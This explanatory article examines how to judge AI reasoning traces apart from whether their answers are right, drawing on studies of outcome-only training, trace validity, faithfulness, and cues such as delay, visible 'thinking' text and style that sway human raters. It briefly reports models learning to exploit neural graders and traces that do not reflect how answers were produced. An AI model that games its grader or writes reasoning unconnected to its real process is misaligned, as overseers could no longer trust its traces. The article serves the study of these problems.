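# Judging the quality of AI reasoning apart from whether its answers are right

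## What it means to judge reasoning apart from its outcome

A reasoning model is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. People read traces to decide whether to trust an answer. Companies also have other AI systems read them to flag bad behaviour or to choose examples for training the next model. Here, "observer" means any human or AI system that reads a trace, and "outcome" means the answer, forecast or action that follows it.

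Good reasoning tends to lead to right answers, so it is hard to tell whether an observer is judging the reasoning or only the outcome. Someone who praises the reasoning behind every right answer and faults the reasoning behind every wrong one will look like a decent judge of reasoning without having read any of it. Finding out whether an observer can judge the reasoning itself requires a careful definition of "good reasoning" and a test that someone who looked only at the answers would fail.

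### Where the trace comes from

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for 15% of 80. The model writes its working between two markers: 10% of 80 is 8, 5% is half of that, or 4, and the two add up to 12. It then states the answer, 12. The model produces all of this text in the same way, one word or word fragment at a time, each depending on the text so far. The working can therefore influence the answer, but nothing guarantees that it does.

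The Chinese company DeepSeek published a widely copied way to train such models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes a group of 16 attempts. A program rewards each attempt if its final answer matches the known one, and also rewards it for putting the working between the right markers. The training algorithm then makes everything in the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, including the trace, and everything in those that scored below it less likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether the steps in the trace are correct, so a trace with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same boost as a flawless one.

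DeepSeek deliberately did not grade the reasoning in the trace. Its researchers suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would hold the model back. They had also seen models learn to exploit neural graders, scoring well without doing the task better. During training, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. This made the traces easier to read but did not make the reasoning more correct, and it slightly reduced performance.

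The effect of leaving steps unchecked during training is hard to measure in ordinary prose traces, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, built a case where a program could check every step. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces from a standard search algorithm, and then applied answer-only training like DeepSeek's. For a model trained on cave-like mazes, the share of mazes solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of solved mazes with a fully valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A second model, trained on a different type of maze, improved its accuracy while its traces stayed about 98% valid. Answer-only training therefore doesn't always make traces less valid, but it doesn't ensure that they stay valid either.

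### Four properties that are easy to run together

When someone calls a piece of AI reasoning "good", they may have any of four things in mind.

Perceived quality is how careful, clear or thoughtful an observer says the reasoning is, so it depends partly on the observer. Three other properties don't depend on anyone reading the reasoning. Validity is whether each step follows from what came before and rests on true or justified premises. Faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Accuracy is whether the outcome is right.

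Judging validity takes more than checking each step, because a trace can consist entirely of correct steps and still not establish its answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) therefore has its graders ask separately whether every step is justified, whether the trace pursues the user's question, and whether it establishes the model's submitted answer. The graders give the answer's correctness its own score.

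Each pair of properties can come apart:

| What comes apart | Example |
|---|---|
| High perceived quality, low validity | A confident, well-organised medical explanation rests on one false anatomical fact |
| High validity, low perceived quality | A correct proof switches between two languages and skips all the courtesies |
| Right outcome, low validity | "10% of 80 is 9, half of that is 3, so 15% is 12" |
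| High validity, wrong outcome | A forecaster weighs the evidence well, says 70%, and the event does not happen |
| High validity, low faithfulness | A model has memorised the answer and writes a clean derivation that played no part in producing it |
| High faithfulness, low validity | A model really does rely on the false premise that it writes down |

The medical case comes from *From Small to Large* (2026), which compares two models from the same developer on one exam question. Their explanations match in length, form and confidence but differ on a single anatomical fact, which decides the answer. The study describes this as typical of wrong answers among the models it tested. The reasoning follows coherently from a false premise, so an observer looking for confusion will miss the error.

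The case of the memorised answer is also plausible. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks, rewarding it only for its answers. On 18 of those tasks, cutting the reasoning trace short barely changed the answer.

### A hundred decisions

Set faithfulness and perceived quality aside for a moment. Reasoning can be good or bad (that is, valid or not) and the outcome right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Suppose 100 decisions fall out like this:

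| | Right outcome | Wrong outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Bad reasoning | 20 | 30 | 50 |

In this example, good reasoning leads to the right outcome 80% of the time, and bad reasoning 40% of the time. An observer who reads none of the reasoning and approves it whenever the outcome is right will approve 40 of the 50 good pieces of reasoning and 20 of the 50 bad ones. These approval rates of 80% and 40% make the observer look skilled at judging reasoning.

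However, the observer approves all 60 decisions with right outcomes, whether their reasoning was good or bad, and none of the 40 with wrong outcomes. Within either group, the observer shows no ability to tell good reasoning from bad. The observer appeared skilled only because good reasoning and right outcomes tend to occur together.

How often the quality of reasoning and the outcome disagree depends on the task. In mathematics, a complete argument from true premises can't end in a wrong answer, so good reasoning rarely has a wrong outcome. In forecasting or medicine, this happens more often because of bad luck. Bad reasoning with a right outcome occurs in nearly every kind of task. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports on 146 olympiad-type mathematics problems. The models' final answers were right on 117 of them, or 80.1%, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those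 right answers. In one of the three groups of problems, the models gave 13 right answers and no sound solutions. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studied much smaller models, reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers, depending on the model. Those figures are best treated as rough estimates, because they depend on where the study set the cut-off on its own reasoning score.

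The format of a question can also affect whether a correct answer reflects sound reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) describes models that make a calculation error and then pick the nearest option, which is the correct one. On true-or-false questions, some models guess first and write their reasons afterwards.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write right answers with sound reasons, right answers with flawed reasons and wrong answers with flawed reasons, and then asked each model to classify its own responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the averages were 0.66, 0.58 and 0.79 respectively. Because the study measures whether a model agrees with itself, not whether it is correct, these results only hint that models find flawed reasons harder to spot behind a right answer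 than behind a wrong one.

### The test of independence

The example of the non-reading observer suggests a two-part test of whether an observer judges only the reasoning. Among cases with the same outcome, the observer's ratings should rise when the reasoning is better. Among cases with equally good reasoning, the ratings should stay the same when the outcome changes.

As a regression, a standard method for separating two influences on one quantity, this is

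rating = a + b × validity + c × outcome + error

with validity and outcome each coded 1 or 0. The test asks for b above zero and c equal to zero. The non-reader has b = 0 and c = 1. A perfect reader has b = 1 and c = 0. If an analyst leaves the outcome out of the equation, the non-reader gets a slope of 0.4 on validity, which is the 80% minus 40% from before and is entirely spurious. An observer may also notice bad reasoning only when the answer is wrong, because the wrong answer sends them back to look for the mistake. A single b averages over that, so it is worth also estimating b separately for right and wrong outcomes.

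None of this requires validity and accuracy to be uncorrelated, and reasoning would be of little use if they were. The perfect reader described earlier approves the 50 good pieces of reasoning and rejects the rest without knowing any outcomes. This reader approves 67% of the decisions that turned out right (40 of 60) and 25% of those that turned out wrong (10 of 40). The ratings correlate with the outcomes, as they should, but only because both are related to validity. Among equally valid pieces of reasoning, the ratings don't vary with the outcome. The test allows this indirect correlation and rules out only ratings that are directly influenced by the outcome.

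The test requires some cases where validity and outcome disagree. If every good argument led to a right answer and every bad one to a wrong answer, the test couldn't separate the effect of validity from the effect of outcome. The result also depends on how finely validity is measured. Suppose the researchers score reasoning only as good or bad, while a perceptive observer also separates the excellent from the merely acceptable. Excellent reasoning comes out right more often, so c will rise above zero even though the observer has judged correctly. An experiment avoids this problem by showing different people the same trace with different reported outcomes. Psychologists use this method to study outcome bias, the habit of grading a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was knowable at the time.

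Telling an observer to judge reasoning separately from correctness doesn't ensure that they will. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) includes a grading guide that asks AI judges for a correctness score based only on the chosen option and a separate 0-to-5 score for reasoning quality. Separate scores are sensible, but a regression would still have to show whether correctness affects the reasoning score.

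### Telling right from wrong, or just saying yes more often

In many experiments, human or AI judges see an answer, with or without its reasoning trace, and decide whether the answer is right. This is a simpler question than whether the reasoning is good. The hit rate is the share of right answers that a judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right. A judge discriminates between right and wrong answers when its hit rate is well above its false acceptance rate.

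Suppose an observer accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones without seeing the reasoning traces, and 80% and 50% with them. Both rates have risen by 20 points, so the gap between them is still 30 points. The traces have made the observer more likely to accept any answer, but have hardly changed the observer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the rates had moved to 80% and 30%, the traces would have helped.

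A plain count of correct verdicts can hide this. If 80% of the answers are right, the more agreeable observer's share of correct verdicts rises from 62% to 74%, and a study that reported only that figure would seem to show that traces help. If only 20% of the answers are right, the same change in behaviour lowers the share from 68% to 56%. So a study needs to report both rates, or at least how many of its answers were right.

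### Whether to assess the process at all

Judging reasoning takes much more work than checking the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for doing it. It starts from the fact that a model can reach the same right answer in quite different ways. The model may have recalled the answer from training, picked the option that best fits the wording, or worked the problem out. A score for final answers doesn't distinguish these, so a developer can't use it to find out what went wrong or whether success will carry over to a new problem. The steps also matter in their own right when a student learns from them or a software agent acts on each one as it goes.

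One proposal is that claims about reasoning should come with a grade of evidence. At the lowest grade, a study reports only answers. At the next, it shows traces but doesn't test them, which still counts as weak evidence under this proposal. At the highest, it checks the steps, by machine where possible, and reports two figures. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps in a trace, and the verified solution rate is the share of traces with no incorrect steps. These can differ greatly. If every trace has ten steps and exactly one is wrong, the step validity rate is 90% and the verified solution rate is zero.

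One objection is that the trace may not show what the model really did. Nwadike and colleagues accept this, but answer that researchers should measure and improve faithfulness rather than assume it before starting. That seems fair for research, but is less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on a trace today.

The practical objection is harder to answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), though critical of answer-only scoring, grants that such scoring is simple, objective and easy to compare across models. Checking individual steps has none of these advantages. Xiao and Zhu point out that expert labels for steps are scarce and expensive, and that a hard problem has far too many valid solution paths to list. They say most research still judges by the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) raises another problem, arguing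 that a judge that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to be reliable about the reasoning behind it.

Rewarding only correct answers may even improve the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, assume only that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, as in the 100 decisions. With those numbers, the average reward is 0.6 per attempt, while attempts with good reasoning average 0.8 and those with bad reasoning 0.4. Training reinforces attempts that score above average, so by their argument good reasoning should become steadily more common even though nobody checks it.

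The argument is right about averages. But the reward, like the observer who reads nothing, treats the 20 bad pieces of reasoning with right outcomes the same as the 40 good ones. The predicted improvement also doesn't always happen. In the cave-like mazes of Valmeekam and colleagues, the proportion with both a right path and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39% as accuracy rose, calculated by multiplying the two reported shares.

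Their most awkward result for those who favor judging the process came from training further models on traces shuffled between mazes, so that each trace belonged to an unrelated problem. These models solved about as many mazes as those trained on the proper traces, and far more on some types of maze. If the only goal is right answers, valid traces may not be worth the effort. The case for judging the process then has to rest on the other uses of traces: catching errors before they do harm, understanding failures, and knowing how far to trust an answer that nobody can check.

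How much we can infer about reasoning from an answer also depends on the problem's difficulty. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested a model on mazes of increasing difficulty, 93.2% of its correct solutions to the easiest mazes had valid traces, compared with 51.8% for the hardest. On the hardest mazes, a correct path was therefore weak evidence that the search before it was sound.

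## How delay, visible thinking and style make AI reasoning look thoughtful

People can judge the same reasoning to be better or worse depending on how it is presented. Researchers test this by changing details such as how long an AI's answer takes to appear, then asking people to rate the answer. The effects are mostly small, but they show what people respond to when they can't easily check the substance.

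### A longer wait

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a delay might make an AI's answers look better, though computer designers have long treated delay as purely a drawback. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, analysed data from 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants. Each completed three writing tasks with help from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. About half did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan for a school website. The rest did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wants to leave marketing to become an artist.

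The researchers randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply. The server requested the reply immediately, held it until the time was up, and then released the words at the same speed for everyone. The length of the wait therefore didn't depend on how much work the model had done. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor, with no label suggesting that the AI was thinking.

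Afterwards, participants rated the replies on seven scales, each from 1 to 7. For thoughtfulness, they rated how far they agreed that the replies "were thoughtful and took the nuances of the task into account". The average was 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and barely higher, at 6.11, after 20. The rise from 2 to 9 seconds is about a third of a standard deviation, calculated from the reported averages and spreads. Delay accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in the thoughtfulness ratings (partial eta squared = 0.037).

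Usefulness ratings also rose, from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 (partial eta squared = 0.032 for delay overall). According to the paper's abstract, replies were rated more useful after both longer waits than after the short one, but only the 9-second comparison was statistically significant. Delay had no significant effect on clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trust or whether the replies met expectations. With seven scales, one or two might differ by chance. The thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007) is right at the threshold under a standard correction for seven tests, and the usefulness result (p = 0.028) misses it. The effect on thoughtfulness is therefore probably real, but the effect on usefulness is less certain. Neither effect depended on the type of task.

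Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference to them, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% were happy to wait if the answer turned out to be good. Tan and colleagues connect the belief that the AI was thinking to the effort heuristic, the habit of judging how good something is by how much effort seems to have gone into it. For example, people will rate a poem more highly if they hear that the poet spent longer on it.

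Long waits also had drawbacks. About 14% of those who commented suspected a technical fault, such as a dropped internet connection, especially after 20-second waits and in advice tasks. Another 7% described frustration, anxiety or distraction, and such comments grew more common as the wait lengthened. Of the 12 people who said they had changed how they used the assistant, 7 were in the 20-second group. On average, though, frustration stayed between 10 and 17 on a 100-point scale, with no significant effect of delay, and people sent about as many prompts with 20-second waits as with 2-second waits.

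One weakness is that participants held live conversations, so they didn't all read the same replies. Random assignment should have evened out the quality of replies across groups, but a few people who faced long waits said they had put more detail into each prompt, which may have gotten them slightly better answers. Showing everyone identical output would rule this out. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI image generation in which users sometimes rated identical content higher after longer waits.

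### A display of "thinking"

Many chatbots now show text about what they are doing while users wait for an answer. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) studied how such text affects people who ask for personal advice. Its 234 participants each told a GPT-4o chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and, separately, about a recent situation that had upset them. One group saw no thinking text. A second saw an emotionally supportive statement for five seconds before the advice, in which the chatbot said it aimed to validate the user's feelings. A third saw a statement of expertise, which promised guidance based on evidence and reliable knowledge.

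The statements described the chatbot's aims and contained no steps towards an answer, so they were not reasoning traces in the usual sense. They also did not affect the advice, which the researchers generated with the same prompt for all three groups.

| Average rating | No thinking | Emotional support | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
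| Overall empathy (0–100) | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

Compared with no visible thinking, the emotional statements significantly raised ratings of emotional responsiveness (by about half a standard deviation), overall empathy and warmth. The expertise statements significantly raised only ratings of understanding and trust. Their effect on competence ratings was in the expected direction, but the differences between the three groups could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Cox and colleagues include competence among the perceptions that visible thinking shaped, but the support for this comes from written comments, in which many participants called the expert-sounding chatbot competent and logical.

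The comparisons with the first group are flawed because only the groups that saw thinking had the extra five-second pause. Given what Tan and colleagues found, either the words or the wait could have raised those groups' ratings. Comparing the two kinds of statement is fairer because both stayed on screen for the same time. The emotional statements still scored about ten points higher on emotional responsiveness (p = 0.047), so the wording itself seems to matter.

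Some participants treated the statements as evidence about the advice. One in the expertise group said that seeing the chatbot's thoughts confirmed that its information came from sources it considered reliable. But the chatbot produced the advice in the same way for people who saw no such statements.

The displays could also backfire. Some people found the emotional statements patronising or fake, or excessive for a problem with a habit. A communication style may need to suit the situation, as a researcher also says of moral dilemmas in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. Other participants felt let down when basic advice followed an impressive preamble, and one said "the effort displayed did not match the outcome".

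### Moral advice and the style of the answer

Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so raters can't check whether the AI got it right. They have to judge the reasoning itself, which makes it especially important to control for style.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why ten acts were or weren't wrong. The acts ranged from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, they paired a highly rated student answer with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared the pairs on ten qualities, without knowing that an AI had written any of the answers. Only seven guessed that an AI had written some of the text.

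Raters modestly preferred the AI's answers overall. Averaged over the ten qualities, the median rater favoured the AI by 1.4 on a scale where 10 would mean choosing it every time. The effect size was large (r = 0.64), but it mainly reflects how consistently raters favoured the AI rather than how strongly. The preference was strongest for intelligence and rationality, and there was none for compassion.

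The researchers then told people that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The median rater got seven of the ten right, and 80% of raters got more than half right (r = 0.74). So people could prefer the AI's answers without knowing their source and still recognise most of them later. When asked how the answers differed, about 70% mentioned word choice and about 70% mentioned length.

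Aharoni and colleagues partly controlled for style and length. They corrected grammar, removed phrases such as "In my opinion" and capped the AI's answers at 600 characters. The AI's answers were still 25% longer than the students' on average (405 characters versus 324). This may have influenced the ratings, since raters of forecasts also rely on length. The researchers deliberately left length and wording unmatched to keep the answers natural, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the AI's reasoning from a preference for its prose. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to style.

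*AI Argues Differently* (2025) compares human and AI comments on an online debating forum and finds that the AI comments are more like textbook arguments, with stated justifications, explicit respect for others and a positive tone. A simple program can detect AI-written comments by these habits. Readers might well take the same habits for careful thought.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Some 900 raters, who didn't know that an AI was involved, found its advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. They saw no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Hiding the source removed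 any prejudice for or against AI, but the writing still differed in style. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language, which could explain part of its advantage but not all of it.

In a later experiment with the same columnist, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to match the style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They also chose 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. Some of the columns Dillion and colleagues used may have been in GPT-4o's training data, so that model could have drawn on Appiah's published answers.

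With the style matched, raters found the two sources about equally useful (d = 0.08, well within chance). When they had to choose between them, they picked the AI's advice 57% of the time. A panel of academics and clergy did so 55.5% of the time, but only 11 panelists made these choices and the result was not significant. The ratings showed a weaker preference for the AI than in the earlier study, as would be expected if style had helped it there. This isn't proof, because the model, the dilemmas and the questions also differed.

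Meincke and colleagues then ran a cleaner test with a larger group. Some participants read pairs of answers labeled as human or AI, and others read the same pairs without labels. People chose the AI's advice 53.7% of the time without labels and 46.8% with them. Because the text was identical, only the labels can account for the difference of about seven percentage points.

People can react to who they think wrote a text even when it isn't labelled. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 people read human and AI justifications for moral and everyday choices. They tended to disagree with justifications they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" predicted whether they thought the author was a human or an AI, but were not directly associated with agreement. A tidy answer may therefore benefit from looking careful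 but still meet more disagreement because readers think an AI wrote it.

### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Psychologists have found that people often treat this ease as a sign of truth, even when it comes from the typeface, the phrasing or having seen the claim before.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out well against the background and others in colours that were harder to read. People judged the easily read statements true slightly more often than chance, and the others at about chance. People also find a plausible statement more believable when they have met it before, whether or not it is true. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people thought unfamiliar sayings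 more accurate when they rhymed than when they were reworded to say the same thing without rhyming. The advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate the wording from the meaning.

AI models write grammatical, well-organised prose about almost anything, so it is reasonable to expect their reasoning to benefit from this effect even when it is wrong. However, none of the AI experiments above varied ease of reading on its own. Garcia and colleagues also found no association between typing errors and lower agreement, which counts against the simplest version of this idea, that ease of reading directly produces agreement.

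Fluency and the effort heuristic can both apply to the same answer, because readers like text that is easy for them to read and also like to think that its author worked hard on it. An answer that arrives after a pause and then reads smoothly can benefit from both.

### Can perceived thoughtfulness still track quality?

The experiments on delay, visible thinking and moral advice don't show that ratings of thoughtfulness are worthless, because none of them measured how strongly ratings respond to the quality of the reasoning. An experiment that changes the delay while keeping average quality the same can show that delay affects ratings, but not how much quality affects them. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the quality of the reasoning while holding the cue fixed, for instance by planting errors in half the answers.

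A cue such as delay is most likely to mislead when raters can barely tell sound answers from flawed ones, because its effect on ratings can then outweigh the effect of quality. In the latency experiment, waiting 9 seconds instead of 2 raised thoughtfulness ratings by 0.33 points. If sound answers averaged 6 and flawed ones 4, that increase would rarely change which answer was rated higher. If flawed answers averaged 5.8, a slow flawed answer would on average be rated above a fast sound one.

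In everyday use, a long wait is often a sign of more work. Reasoning models take longer when they write longer traces, and companies offer slower modes because the extra reasoning can improve accuracy. Tan and colleagues deliberately delayed replies so that a longer wait no longer meant more work, and any company could do the same to make its product look more thoughtful.

People seem to notice substance too. The participants who complained to Cox and colleagues that the advice was basic were not misled by how thoughtful it looked. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, reading the answers generally made people more willing to choose the AI, but on four of the 20 dilemmas it made them less willing. On those four, Appiah had given clear instructions, while the AI's advice was more abstract.

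It is especially hard to tell whether ratings of moral advice track its quality. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating the average view of online raters as more reliable than a judgment that the columnist, Appiah, thought about at length. This is a fair objection to calling the AI's advice better, though it doesn't show that the advice is worse. Expert raters help somewhat, but style can influence them too.

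Some faults in reasoning can be found without knowing the right answer. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researcher Maier warns that highly rated AI advice isn't necessarily sound. In that research, models favoured inaction more strongly than people do, and they showed a bias between the words "yes" and "no" that people lacked. If an adviser's verdict changes when a question is reworded so that "yes" means not acting instead of acting, its reasoning is faulty whichever verdict is correct. Each answer may still read well on its own, so a rater who sees only one can't notice the inconsistency.

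## Whether reading the reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

Showing people an AI's reasoning can help them catch its mistakes, or it can make them more likely to believe any answer it gives. To tell these effects apart, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees no reasoning and separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The first experiment below has both, but it is small.

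### Explanations for hard exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct verdict. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random.

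The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, while the third saw the answer with a summary of that trace written by a different model. The last two groups saw text that a model had written after the answer was produced. For the fourth group, the model argued that the answer was right, and for the fifth, it gave arguments for and against the answer.

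Palod and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the hit rate. Because exactly half the answers were right, these two figures also give the false acceptance rate:

false acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the group that saw only answers, this is 60.9% × 46.7 / 53.3, or 53.4%. The other groups work out as follows.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct verdicts |
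|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.4% | 7.5 | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 20.7 | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 12.6 | 56.2% |
| Arguments for | 75.0% | 58.5% | 16.5 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

The paper also prints acceptance rates directly, and these differ from the recomputed ones by up to 1.4 points.

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". They say that only arguments both for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for the full trace don't fit that summary. Reading it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points, to 76%, but acceptance of wrong answers by only 2 points, to 55%. Under the standard model of such judgments, if persuasion alone had caused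 that rise for right answers, acceptance of wrong answers would have reached about 70%.

The full trace and the two-sided arguments produced the same share of correct verdicts and almost the same gap. The statistic d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones separately from how readily they accept answers, was 0.57 for the trace, 0.54 for the two-sided arguments and 0.19 for the answer alone. Trace readers accepted more answers overall, about 65%, compared with about 57% both for people who read the two-sided arguments and for people who saw no reasoning.

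Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. By their own figures, the summary group did too, though only by a few points.

The samples are too small to make any of these differences reliable. Each group made roughly 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so every acceptance rate has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The true margins are wider, because each person contributed several judgments. Compared with showing the answer alone, showing the trace widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers by 13 points, but that figure has a margin of error of at least 19 points. The two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 6.5 points, or six or seven judgments. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. Their data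 give some support to the view that traces help a little, but are too imprecise to rule out that traces only persuade or to establish that two-sided arguments work better.

Part of the mismatch comes from the measure that Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. In their results, however, it was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% among those who read the trace. They suggest that the answer-only figure was high because people had too little information to tell right from wrong, which implies that the explanations gave people some useful information.

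In the study, whether people found a trace helpful was linked more strongly to whether they accepted its answer than to whether the answer was right. After each verdict, people said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, and for 56.5% of the full traces. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. The published figures imply that the answers were right about 55% of the time in the first case and about 44% in the second. People rated helpfulness after their verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer.

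### Solving logic problems with an AI assistant

People often use an AI's reasoning to work out their own answer rather than to grade the AI. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 American adults ten logical-reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants could chat freely with an AI assistant and had to consult it at least once per question. The researchers chose questions on which the AI scored five out of ten, so a person who always followed it would also score five.

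One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw each answer with a short summary of the reasoning. The last group saw the full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer.

| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participant's own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
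| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Fernandes and colleagues predicted before collecting data that either kind of reasoning would raise scores and that summaries would give people the most accurate view of their own performance. Neither prediction held. Summaries had almost no effect on scores (d = −0.05) but significantly raised trust. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because both groups used the same model, GPT-5.

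People's scores could have stayed the same even if the summaries changed how often they followed the AI. The AI was right on half the questions, so if the summaries had made people more willing to follow it whether it was right or wrong, they would have gained about as many correct answers as they lost. People who ignored the summaries would also have scored the same. Separate figures for how often people followed right and wrong advice would distinguish these possibilities, but Fernandes and colleagues don't report them.

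The full-trace group did clearly worse than the answer-only group, by 0.72 questions (d = −0.54), but there are at least three possible causes, which may have combined: the trace itself, the model that produced it, and hiding the answer behind a button. GPT-5 reveals only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to produce the full traces. They matched the two models on the number of questions answered correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that the models' wrong answers were equally convincing, or that they handled follow-up questions equally well. Fernandes and colleagues argue that hiding the answer gave people a chance to think for themselves, so it should have raised scores if it had any effect. That is plausible, but it also made the answer harder to get at and left people to extract a conclusion from a long trace.

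The same doubt applies to overestimation. Participants in all three groups thought they had answered about eight questions correctly, so the full-trace group overestimated more because its members scored lower.

Reading the reasoning also had no measurable effect on how well people could tell when they were right. In every group, people's estimates of their total score barely correlated with their actual score (0.10 or below). On single questions, their confidence was only 5 to 7 points higher (out of 100) when they were right than when they were wrong, and the format made no significant difference.

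In Fernandes and colleagues' study, people who saw reasoning rated the assistant as more interesting and exciting, and those who rated it that way tended to overestimate their own scores more. Trust didn't predict overestimation once the researchers accounted for this enjoyment. They attributed the pattern to processing fluency, meaning that people took a smooth experience as a sign that they had done well. The link between enjoyment and overestimation is a correlation, so confident people may have enjoyed the experience more.

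Participants described using the same text in different ways. In the full-trace group, 35% mainly took their answers from the AI, and 10% found the traces a burden, with some asking the assistant to shorten them. Only 21% described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the AI's reasoning. In the summary group, 29% did this, and one of them wrote of disagreements with the AI, "If I was not persuaded then I would stick with my answer".

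### Errors planted in the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether readers can find faults in the reasoning itself. They had GPT-5 solve 140 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering and present its work in six formats. They kept 27 problems on which all six versions reached the right answer. For nine of these, they inserted a single error into some of the versions, either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

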